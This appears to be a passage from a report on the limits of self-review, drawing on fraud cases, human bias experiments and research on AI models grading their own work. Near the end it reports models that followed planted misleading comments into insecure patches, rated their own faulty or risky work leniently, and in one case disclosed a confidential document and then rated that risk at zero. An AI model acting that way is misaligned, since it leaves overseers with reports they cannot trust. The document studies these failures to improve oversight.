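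The association with fewer lawsuits could have another cause. Internal Auditor quotes the researchers' finding that companies with weaker governance, weaker internal controls or signs of manipulated earnings use their reporting systems less. Such companies might face more lawsuits even if every employee used the hotline. Researchers can adjust for the faults they can measure, but it is hard to tell from company records how willing a manager is to listen. The data also come only from companies that already had a reporting system, so they are better evidence about the effects of using one than about the effects of installing one.

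How managers respond to reports probably matters as well. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) tested such systems in a laboratory, with mild and hesitant punishment for misconduct. As its title indicates, a reporting system can make matters worse if the company does little with the reports.

These findings apply fairly directly to an AI laboratory with hundreds of employees. If nobody raises a concern before a release, the board should find out whether staff know how to raise one and what happened to the last person who did. Someone who runs an agent alone can test her complaints channel by asking a friend to report an invented error and checking whether the report reaches a human. Without such a test, an empty complaints folder is weak evidence that the agent is working properly.

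### Charities that lost money

US charities have had to disclose significant "asset diversions" in their annual tax returns since 2008. A diversion is any unauthorised use of a charity's assets, such as theft or embezzlement. It is significant if it exceeds $250,000, or 5% of the charity's annual receipts or total assets. Charities also describe their governance in the same return. Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2015) used these returns in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations*. About half of the affected charities were small, spending less than $1 million a year.

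The researchers matched 764 reports of a diversion between 2008 and 2012 with 764 returns from charities that reported none. Each pair came from the same year and field of work and was as close as possible in size. They then estimated which of 11 arrangements went with a lower risk of a diversion, after allowing for the other ten and for characteristics such as the charity's age and growth.

| Arrangement | Charities with a diversion | Matched charities | Link with lower risk after adjustment |
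|---|---|---|---|
| External audit | 52% | 67% | Yes |
| Board receives the tax return before filing | 73% | 80% | Yes |
| Audit committee | 51% | 64% | Not clear |
| Independent board members (average share) | 81% | 84% | Not clear |
| No family or business ties among key people | 77% | 81% | Not clear |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | 66% | 76% | Yes |
| Whistleblower policy | 45% | 53% | Not clear |
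| Management kept in-house | 86% | 92% | Yes |
| Municipal bond debt | 6% | 10% | Yes |
| Government grants | 46% | 33% | Yes |
| Restricted donations | 40% | 51% | Yes |

Harris and colleagues report that a diversion was 38% less likely at charities with municipal bond debt or government grants, and about 35% less likely at those with an audit or in-house management. These percentages appear to be raw logistic regression coefficients. Converting them into odds gives reductions of about 32% and 30%, which are still substantial.

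Bondholders and donors who restrict their gifts have a reason to watch how a charity uses its money, and they often have a right to information. But lenders also choose where to lend, and a charity with chaotic accounts may never be able to issue a bond. The lower risk of diversion among charities with bond debt could therefore come from the lenders' selection rather than their monitoring. Only about 48 of the charities with a diversion had such debt.

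The result for government grants is weaker than it looks. Grants were more common among the charities with a diversion, and became less common only after the researchers adjusted for complexity, measured as a charity's number of revenue sources, including donations, government grants and fees. The adjusted figures therefore compare a charity that receives grants and donations with, for example, one that receives fees and donations. Something about charities that depend on fees could produce the same result without any government monitoring.

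The finding on audits is more convincing because one likely bias works against it. A charity can disclose only the thefts it discovers, and an auditor makes discovery more likely, so audited charities should report more diversions, all else being equal, but they reported fewer. In ACFE's data on losses, by contrast, better discovery makes the control look more effective than it is. However, the association between audits and fewer diversions disappeared in 2008 and 2009, when the financial crisis disrupted many charities' finances, and Harris and colleagues do not claim that any of their results prove causation.

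Having a whistleblower policy made no clear difference after adjustment. This is compatible with Stubben and Welch's results, because a charity can report having a policy that its volunteers have never read. An audit committee may have shown no separate link because charities with a committee usually have an audit too.

The result for in-house management need not contradict the PCAOB staff's advice that small companies can bring in outsiders. The tax return question covers outside parties that run the charity by hiring staff, planning budgets or supervising programmes, not firms that only process the payroll. Hiring a company to run everything moves the combined duties to another organisation, where the board may find them harder to see. A business that pays a contractor to configure an AI agent, operate it and report on its performance does much the same, and should itself keep at least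 the bank statements and the logs.

The board's review of the tax return is the cheapest of the arrangements clearly linked to lower risk. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a short, regular report sent to the client or owner before the operator files it away.

### Reviewers who know the organisation well

Until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned the practice in 2002, a US company could hire its external auditor to do its internal auditing as well. The auditor might then rely on tests its own firm had carried out, which is a form of self-review. In *Internal Audit Outsourcing and the Risk of Misleading or Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Prawitt, Sharp and Wood (2012) set out two opposing predictions about such bans. Auditors who do extra work for a client may understand it better and so audit it better, but they may also avoid challenging aggressive accounting for fear of losing a profitable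 customer.

The researchers compared the risk of misleading or fraudulent figures in the accounts of companies from before the ban. Companies that used their external auditor for internal audit work did not have a higher risk. This is evidence against assuming that an auditor must have no other involvement in the work it checks. It does not justify letting managers check themselves, because the auditor was still a separate firm with its own reputation to protect. The result may also reflect which companies chose the arrangement, since those with nothing to hide may have been more willing to let their auditor see more.

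Bank supervisors face a similar choice. In the United States, they station resident examiners at the largest banks to work with the same managers month after month. This access can show examiners which reports executives actually use and which risks staff argue about. But it may also lead to capture, where examiners come to share the bank's view of itself and stop asking difficult questions.

Inspections of Italian mutual banks uncovered unreported bad loans, which supports the case for close access. But those inspectors typically left after about two months, so the results don't show how three years in the same building would affect an examiner's judgement.

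The loan officers in Argentina were slow to contradict their own earlier advice, which offers some indirect evidence about long relationships. A resident examiner who approved a bank's risk model two years ago has a similar reason not to find fault with it now, even without friends or hopes of a job at the bank. But finding a problem may help an examiner's career, whereas reporting one hurt the loan officers' careers. Neither the Italian nor the Argentine study compared resident examiners with visiting ones, so neither measured capture.

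Embedded assessors at AI companies will have the same advantages and face the same pressures. An assessor who works inside a laboratory for a year may learn that staff distrust a safety test, which a visitor reading the final report would probably miss. But the assessor may also have helped improve that test and become reluctant to criticise it. The assessor's organisation could keep the access and reduce this risk by sending a colleague every few months to repeat part of the work from the original records. The colleague should choose which part to repeat and report to someone other than the first assessor.

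## Three cases in which one party ran and checked the work

Official inquiries and court records show in detail how people who checked their own work kept problems hidden at a British bank, in a small American city and at an aircraft manufacturer. Company records rarely show this, though they can link weak controls to later trouble.

### A trader who settled his own trades

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of trading losses at its Singapore futures subsidiary. Nick Leeson had been the subsidiary's general manager and head trader since 1992. He also ran its back office, which recorded and settled trades and reconciled the firm's records with the exchange's. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that quotes the official inquiry at length, explains that this gave him the final say on payments, accounting entries and reports to London.

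Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Leeson's job was to buy them on whichever of the Singapore and Osaka exchanges was cheaper and sell them on the other. This carries little risk, because a gain on one side roughly offsets a loss on the other. Without permission, he also bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices, and he hid those trades in an account numbered 88888. A systems consultant removed the account from the daily reports to London at Leeson's request.

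Leeson's control of the back office let him invent profits as well as hide losses. When account 88888 traded with an official Barings account, he had staff change the prices in the books so that the official account gained and the hidden one lost. According to Maitland Chambers' summary of a later court ruling, *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand* (2003), false entries brought the hidden account's balance to zero at the end of most months from February 1993, and Leeson's staff reversed them the next day. He reported a profit of £28.5 million for 1994, a year in which he lost £185 million.

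In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors called Leeson's two roles "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that he stop supervising the back-office staff, signing cheques, approving the reconciliations with the exchange and reconciling the bank accounts. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them that Leeson would give up these duties "with immediate effect". Leeson kept all four, and no senior manager in London checked whether he had given them up. The auditors had also wanted an experienced person to run the back office. Management replied that there was too little work for a full-time treasury and risk manager, but a colleague from another office could have done the reconciliations part-time.

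Barings might have survived if it had acted on the audit. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) puts the hidden losses at just over £200 million at the end of 1994, when the group's recorded capital was about £350 million. By 27 February 1995 the losses had reached £827 million, so about three-quarters of that amount was lost in the last two months. Closing the remaining trades raised the total to £927 million.

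Evidence outside Leeson's control was available in London. Exchanges require traders to deposit cash, called margin, and issue margin calls for more when their positions lose money. According to WatersTechnology's *Report Reveals Baring's Contac System Delivered Details Of Leeson's Trades*, a Singapore government inquiry found that Baring Securities received details of margin calls on all the subsidiary's trades every day. The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that nobody had analysed the information available in London about the hidden account (Hansard, 1995).

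The requests for cash also looked odd. From November 1994, the Singapore office usually asked for a round sum of dollars, split equally between clients' trades and the bank's own. The inquiry thought it "beyond all possibility" that genuine trades would need equal amounts on most days. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, noticed the pattern but blamed poor bookkeeping. The London office kept sending money without matching the requests to any known trades.

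People who had questions often relied on Leeson for the answers. According to Gleeson and Eisenhammer's *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (1995), Hawes went to Singapore in October 1994 to ask about the trading, but Leeson arranged at the last minute to be in London. In January 1995, the Singapore exchange complained about a margin shortfall of about $116 million in account 88888. Jones let Leeson draft the reply, and the operational heads in London did not receive a copy of the complaint.

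External auditors also failed to uncover the problem. Leeson covered the hidden deficit at the end of September 1992 by recording a payment a day before it arrived on 1 October. Deloitte & Touche's Singapore firm accepted the explanation it received. The High Court later held that this was negligent and that a proper investigation would have exposed the account. Coopers & Lybrand's Singapore firm, which audited the subsidiary for 1994, called its controls satisfactory.

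In February 1995 Tony Railton, a settlements clerk, discovered that the breakdown of a cash request was meaningless. A clerk in Singapore had made up figures to match the total. *Why your organization could be the next Barings Bank* recounts that Railton and Jones arranged to discuss the discrepancies with Leeson, who left the office minutes after they confirmed the meeting and never returned. A court later disqualified three Barings directors from managing companies for between four and six years. According to *Directors' Duties*, a university note on the ruling, one reason was that they had left Leeson in full control of both offices.

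### A comptroller who collected the mail

Rita Crundwell became comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 15,700 people, in 1983 and handled all its finances. In December 1990 she opened a bank account in the city's name, labelled it a reserve for sewer projects, and kept sole control of it. By her arrest in April 2012 she had stolen $53.7 million.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois describes one day's transactions in its press release *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*. On 8 September 2009, Crundwell moved $350,000 from two city accounts into a third, then wrote a cheque for the same amount to "Treasurer" and paid it into the secret account. A fake invoice made the payment look like the city's bill for a state sewer project. Later that day she used $225,000 of the money to cover her purchase of a horse.

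Crundwell made 159 fake state invoices to satisfy the city's auditors. If these covered the entire theft, they averaged about $338,000 each, so an auditor who looked at the largest payments should have come across some of them. Sawayda (2015) notes in *Fraud in Dixon Illinois* that the invoices lacked the state logo and a contact phone number. One was dated 31 November. Auditors examine only a sample of documents, and the city's main audit firm, Clifton Gunderson, argued that its audits did not require additional tests for fraud.

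But auditors who read carefully would still have missed better-looking invoices. To expose those, they would have had to ask the state whether it had sent the bill, or go and see whether anyone had built the sewer. Shaw Local's *Dixon to recoup $40 million* (2013) reports that two people who worked on the audit said in depositions that the firm had not verified the projects.

Clifton Gunderson was also Crundwell's personal accountant, which may have made it slower to doubt her. In 2005, new rules stopped the firm from auditing the city while also providing other accounting services, and it gave up the audit. Dixon alleged that the firm kept doing the audit work while an accountant from a nearby town signed it. Clifton Gunderson said it had only compiled basic financial information for him.

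Crundwell was often away at horse shows, but for years no one discovered her secret account while she was gone. According to the *Indictment* in the U.S. District Court, Northern District of Illinois, she had a relative collect the city's mail and set aside the statements for that account. City clerk Kathe Swanson normally asked the bank only for the accounts that Crundwell named.

Shaw Local's *Dixon mayor, clerk endured 6 months of silence* (2012) reports that in October 2011, during one of these absences, Swanson needed bank statements for the monthly treasurer's report and this time asked for all of them. One was unfamiliar. FBI agent Garry's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (2012) lists its September transactions as three deposits totalling $785,000, 84 cheques and 40 other withdrawals. Swanson took the statement to the mayor, who saw no withdrawals that looked related to city business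 and went to the FBI.

Surveys link job rotation and mandatory vacations to smaller fraud losses, but the Dixon case suggests that time away achieves little if the absent person still decides which records the replacement sees. The theft continued after the account was found. Crundwell stayed in her job while the FBI built its case, and moved almost $3.6 million into the account between September 2011 and March 2012.

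The city recovered $40 million in a settlement with the two accounting firms and Fifth Third Bank, and spent about $10.3 million of it on legal fees. A new finance director then reorganised the department so that nobody, including her, could complete an entire financial process alone, and the mail now goes straight to City Hall.

### A manufacturer that certified for its regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs in the United States but delegates much of the work to the manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, these employees represented the FAA when they approved parts of a design, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

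Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control program called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The US House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 found strong commercial pressure on the programme. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who did certification work for the FAA felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

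The committee also found that Boeing had withheld safety information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result, and neither did the employees who represented the agency and knew of the result.

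Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA staff responsible for pilot training did not know this when they agreed to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those staff, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots and no other Boeing employee, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

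The FAA depended on Boeing for much of what it knew. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The House committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that an uncorrected MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

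Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020 with a version of MCAS that compares two sensors. A law passed the following month requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. It also penalises managers who interfere with those employees. The FAA can still delegate certification work to manufacturers. It had also begun issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX itself, instead of Boeing, but in September 2025 it allowed the company to issue some of these again, in alternate weeks.

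### Where the reviewers got their evidence

| Case | Outside reviewer | Main source of the reviewer's evidence | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | External auditors | Leeson's books and explanations | Colleagues' questions about cash requests |
| Dixon | External auditors | Crundwell's invoices and records | A statement that the bank sent to a colleague |
| Boeing | FAA | Boeing's tests and descriptions | Two crashes |

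The reviewers in all three cases belonged to separate organisations, but the party under review supplied much of what they examined. An honest, competent reviewer can approve a false account if the person who wrote it also supplied every document. In Java, by contrast, Olken's engineers could measure how much material was missing because they dug into the roads themselves.

Evidence from a third party helps, but it can be incomplete. Dixon alleged in court filings that Fifth Third Bank omitted the secret account when the auditors asked for all the city's accounts. The same bank sent that account's statement to Swanson when she made a similar request. A reviewer can guard against such gaps by comparing two sources, for example by tracing every large transfer out of the known accounts to its destination.

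Barings also shows that independent evidence is useless if nobody examines it. The margin details reached London, and the exchange named the hidden account in its letter. For this evidence to help, someone needed to compare it with Leeson's reports and have the authority to stop the payments to Singapore.

The Dixon case is probably the closest to that of a person who runs an AI agent alone. Suppose she gives a reviewer complete logs for four agents but leaves out a fifth, which uses a separate access key. The reviewer might discover the fifth agent from a list of active keys and charges that comes directly from the company supplying the model, but not by reading the four logs more carefully. The reviewer could then ask the bank and the email provider what the fifth agent had done.

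An outside evaluator of an AI laboratory's model faces much the same difficulty as the FAA, because the laboratory often chooses what the evaluator sees. An evaluator who receives only a summary could miss a result like the ten-second simulator test. Access to the raw results would help whether the laboratory had hidden a bad result or sincerely judged it unimportant. But the evaluator would still need the competence and influence that the Federal Reserve's guidance called for in people who challenge a bank's models.

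### Merged duties that never made the news

These records have gaps. Leeson declined to cooperate with the British inquiry, which also could not obtain some documents from Singapore. Many of the claims about Dixon's auditors come from the city's side of a lawsuit that was settled, so no court decided whether they were true. The warnings also look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, because an inquiry picks out the few messages that mattered from thousands that did not.

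The larger problem is selection, because investigators wrote about these organisations after something had gone badly wrong, and traders who settle their own trades honestly don't prompt inquiries. The High Court found in 2003 that Leeson's control of both offices was usual for small brokers in Singapore and had increased the risk only minimally. The judge was considering what auditors could reasonably have thought in 1992 and 1993, when many firms had the same arrangement and the £827 million loss had not yet come to light. Employees of aircraft manufacturers had also done certification work for the FAA for decades before the MAX.

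If 200 small brokers had merged the two jobs and two had collapsed, the failure rate would be 1%, but someone who read only the inquiry reports would see two failures out of two. To know how much merging the jobs added to the risk, we would also need the failure rate among similar brokers that kept them separate.

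## Laboratory experiments on self-review by people and by AI models

Experiments can measure how often self-review works, which inquiries can't do because they begin with a failure. Experimenters first establish the right answer, by planting errors in a spreadsheet or having experts value a company, and then count how many reviewers get it right.

Self-review can fail through bias or blindness. A biased reviewer knows enough to recognise an error but judges it too kindly because of her role or because the work is hers, as when a bookkeeper approves her own sloppy reconciliation. A reviewer is blind to an error when she repeats the assumption that caused it, so the work looks right to her however strict she is. For example, a bookkeeper who wrongly believes that a supplier charges no sales tax will overlook the missing tax every time she checks. A reviewer with no attachment to the work can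 correct for bias, but catching an error caused by blindness requires a person or test that doesn't share the assumption.

### Private judgements by people in a partisan role

Professional rules restrict self-review because accountants may fail to judge their own work properly even when they mean to. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested the related question of whether people can set aside a partisan role when asked for an honest opinion.

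In the first experiment, 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Some were told that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the others that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. A line in the instructions about an imaginary client was enough to produce this difference. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

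The researchers asked some of the auditors to work out the right accounting before deciding whether to accept the company's version. This had no clear effect on approvals.

The second experiment put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The agents advised their clients and then gave the experimenters a private valuation, which the clients never saw. Agents earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from a good deal for their client, showed the same bias.

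The agents knew that their roles had influenced them, but they underestimated how much. The sellers' agents thought that their role had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought that theirs had lowered them by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap between the two groups' valuations. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% of all the agents' valuations were that close.

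Every agent could earn the accuracy bonus, so the experiments don't show whether it reduced the bias. A lot of bias remained even with the bonus, but $3 is a small incentive. In Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more pollution once their pay depended on accuracy, but many of them had probably known that their earlier figures were false. Paying for accuracy may be better at stopping people from knowingly misreporting than at changing their beliefs.

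A tester employed by an AI laboratory is in a similar position to a seller's agent. She may sincerely want to know whether the model is safe and still read a borderline result as a pass. The board would learn little from her confidence, or from her assurance that she had allowed for her bias.

### Finding mistakes in one's own spreadsheet

Panko (1996), in *Hitting the Wall*, asked 72 business students to build a spreadsheet that priced a bid for a garden-sized wall. A crew of two would work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each, with set figures for materials, fringe benefits and profit. Although the task needed no special knowledge, 27 of the spreadsheets (38%) contained an error. The most common mistake was forgetting that the crew had two people. A student who made only that mistake would bid $998 for a brick wall instead of $1,373.

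Most of the students later got their spreadsheets back, along with 20 minutes of instruction in finding errors. Nobody told them whether their own spreadsheet had an error. Of the 19 students who rechecked a faulty spreadsheet, three fixed it and 12 changed nothing.

The forgotten worker is a good example of blindness. Twenty-four hours at $10 an hour is $240, so a student who checks the arithmetic finds nothing wrong. The error is a number missing from the spreadsheet, so a student who checks each cell won't find it either.

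People checking somebody else's spreadsheet have done better. In two experiments by Galletta and colleagues, accountants and business students found about half of the errors the researchers had planted. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reports an average of 56% for the first experiment. In that experiment, accountants did only slightly better than students, and spreadsheet experience made no difference.

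Authorship may not explain why the success rate was 16% rather than 56%, because the experiments differed in other ways. Galletta's spreadsheets were tidy, while many of Panko's students had put several steps into one cell. Panko counted corrected spreadsheets, and Galletta counted errors found. The students had also already missed their own errors once, so those errors were probably harder to see than typical planted ones. A fair test would give the same faulty spreadsheets to their authors and to other people.

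*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* disputes the idea that people are generally bad at catching their own errors, because research on proofreading does not support it. But it cites evidence that people struggle to recognise things they left out or misdiagnosed. Omissions made up 17 of the 30 errors in Panko's experiment.

So an operator who rereads the instructions she wrote for an AI agent has a fair chance of noticing a payment limit with an extra zero. She is less likely to notice that she never said what to do about refunds. Before reading her instructions, a colleague or client could list the situations the agent will face. This takes less time than reviewing the agent's work.

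### How strict auditors are about a substitute check

People's judgement of whether a compensating control is good enough can depend on things unrelated to the control. *Audit Partner Evaluation of Compensating Controls* (2010) describes an experiment in which 90 audit partners judged how precise a compensating control needed to be and how much testing it required. Partners who knew of an unrelated material weakness elsewhere in the company wanted a more precise control and more testing. Information about the company's overall inherent risk (the risk of error before any controls) made no difference.

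The partners may have let a bad impression of one part of the company affect their view of another, or they may have reasoned sensibly that managers who neglect one control probably neglect others. In either case, the standard they set for the control depended on what they knew about the rest of the company. The experiment had no right answer, so their judgments could not be checked. An operator who believes the rest of her system is sound may therefore accept a fairly coarse check on her agent, although the experiment did not test people who evaluate their own controls.

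### Models that rate their own work

Earlier researchers mostly tested whether AI models prefer their own writing. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues found a link between GPT-4's preference for its own text and its ability to recognise that text, and Wataoka and colleagues traced such preferences to familiar wording. A strong model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, which makes these results hard to interpret.

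Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, avoided this difficulty by keeping the work the same and changing only where it appeared in the conversation. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A conversation with a model consists of turns, in which the user writes a message and the model replies. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- In the same-turn arrangement, the model did the work and rated it in a single reply.
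- In the previous-turn arrangement, the work appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In a fresh context, a new conversation began with a user's message that contained the work and asked for a rating.

In one test, the models wrote patches (small changes to a program) to fix faults reported in real software projects. The projects' automated tests showed which patches worked. The models then rated each patch's correctness on a ten-point scale.

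The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ratings score 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch appeared in a previous turn and 0.89 when it appeared in the same turn.

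Khullar and colleagues found that the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. If a model added two points to every rating, its AUROC would stay the same, and an operator could compensate by raising the pass mark. No pass mark can undo an uneven rise like the one they found, because some failing patches are now rated as highly as working ones.

In another test, this one on security, the researchers planted misleading comments in program files and kept the cases in which a model had followed them and written an insecure patch. They then asked the model how risky the patch was and whether to approve it. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the patch when it was presented as the model's own work as when it was presented in a fresh context.

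In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just disclosed the document itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

#### What set off the bias

Ratings shifted substantially when the patch appeared in the model's own part of the conversation. When the researchers kept the fresh context and told a model either that it had written the patch or that another model had, the average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other.

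The effects were also largest when the model had actually written the work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as Claude's. The layout of the conversation therefore can't explain the whole effect, and Khullar and colleagues conclude that the models recognise their own answers in some way.

The researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of its own code. More reasoning did not consistently improve the ratings.

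The size of the bias outside these tests is uncertain. It appeared in all ten models but not in every combination of model and task, and the tasks were much shorter than a day's work by an agent. In a side test, models rated essays they had not written, and seven of the ten were harsher on average when the essay was presented as their own. The newest models in the experiment came out in August 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

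### Errors that a model can recognise but does not correct

Khullar and colleagues asked models for a rating after the work was done. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct a mistake while they are still writing their answer. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. One of the simplest errors was a claim that 1 + 1 = 3.

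Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as the proportion by which a model's success in recovering from errors falls when the error is in its own reply rather than in a user's message. It averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in a user's message would recover from about 28 of the same errors in its own reply. Despite its name, this is mostly a bias in the sense used here, because the models could recognise these errors when they came from somebody else.

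Training seems to be the main cause. The examples developers use to teach a model how to answer are mostly polished replies, and the typical example contains no correction. Tsui trained one model on 5,306 more examples, many of which included false starts and corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89% on average, with no training. In reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before they answer, the blind spot was small or reversed.

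This is consistent with Khullar and colleagues' finding that more reasoning didn't help, because correcting a sum halfway through an answer is a different task from rating a finished patch honestly. A model that can do the first may still fail at the second, so an operator should not assume that a reasoning model can review its own finished work.

Tsui's most useful result for self-review concerns mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these mistakes as somebody else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, which shows that they could recognise some errors they had let stand in their own work. They missed the remaining 89% to 96% even when they had no reason to defend them. They may have lacked the knowledge to see these errors or failed for some other reason.

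Experiments with planted errors can therefore make bias look like the main problem when blindness is probably the larger one. By the time a model finishes its work, it will have removed most of the obvious mistakes. The errors left are mostly ones it missed, much like those the students missed while building their spreadsheets. Changing the apparent author exposes only a small share of them.

### A second look in a fresh session

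The simplest remedy is to have the model review its work in a new session that contains only the finished product. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the work into a new context, which adds only the price of another request.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested how many errors such a review finds. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten short programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Song planted five errors in each of the 30 and had the same model review them under four conditions. The table gives averages over repeated runs. F1, which has a maximum of 100%, combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were planted errors.

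| Review | What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Reported problems that were planted errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | The full conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, twice | The full conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

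Review in a fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the old session. It also did better than a single review in the old session, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but Song later found that the records of one run were unreliable, excluded that run and withdrew the claim.

Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors. The fresh session found only 40% of the most serious ones. Some reported problems that matched no planted error may have been real faults, so the reviews could be a little more useful than the table suggests.

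Song's results are compatible with those of Khullar and colleagues, who asked for an overall verdict on each patch rather than a list of its faults. In a fresh session, a model can stop going easy on bad work and still miss most of its faults. Song planted the errors after the model had written the work, so the experiment could not show how well a fresh session finds the model's own mistakes. Tsui's figures suggest that it would find few of them.

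A fresh session has a drawback too, because the reviewer can't see what the user asked for. If an operator tells an agent to refund only damaged goods and the agent refunds a late delivery, a reviewer who sees only the refund record has no reason to object. In Song's experiment, adding the original request did not help, but the errors were mostly visible in the work itself. For an agent that must follow specific rules, the operator should give the reviewer those rules but not the agent's explanation of its actions.

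### Whether a different model makes different mistakes

A second model may have learned things that the first did not, so it could catch errors that the first misses through lack of knowledge as well as through bias, but only where the two make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so picking among them at random would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had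 announced any connection between them.

When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking model counted wrong answers as correct if it had given the same ones. It therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from its own company. It also marked stronger models' correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

#### Nine judges and about two votes

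The benefit of adding more models shrinks quickly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it.

A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* is worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Here *r* was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the total above 2.6. Kohli's human comparison gave between four and six votes.

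The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. If the models had made their errors independently, at the same individual rates, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

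Kohli deliberately included many questions that people disagreed about, so the models may share fewer errors on clearer tasks. But a similar test in which models chose the better of two answers also gave about two effective votes. An operator should therefore treat nine models' approval of an agent's report as one second opinion rather than nine separate ones.

#### A different checker or a better one

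Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out why choosing a checker from a different family may achieve less than one would hope. Suppose that two checkers wrongly accept a share *p* and a share *q* of false claims, and that the correlation between these errors is *r*. The share of false claims that both accept is then

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

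The first part is the overlap expected if errors were unrelated, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. In the researchers' main comparison, the correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The table applies these correlations to invented error rates.

| First checker accepts | Second checker accepts | Correlation of errors | Both accept |
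|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of false claims | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
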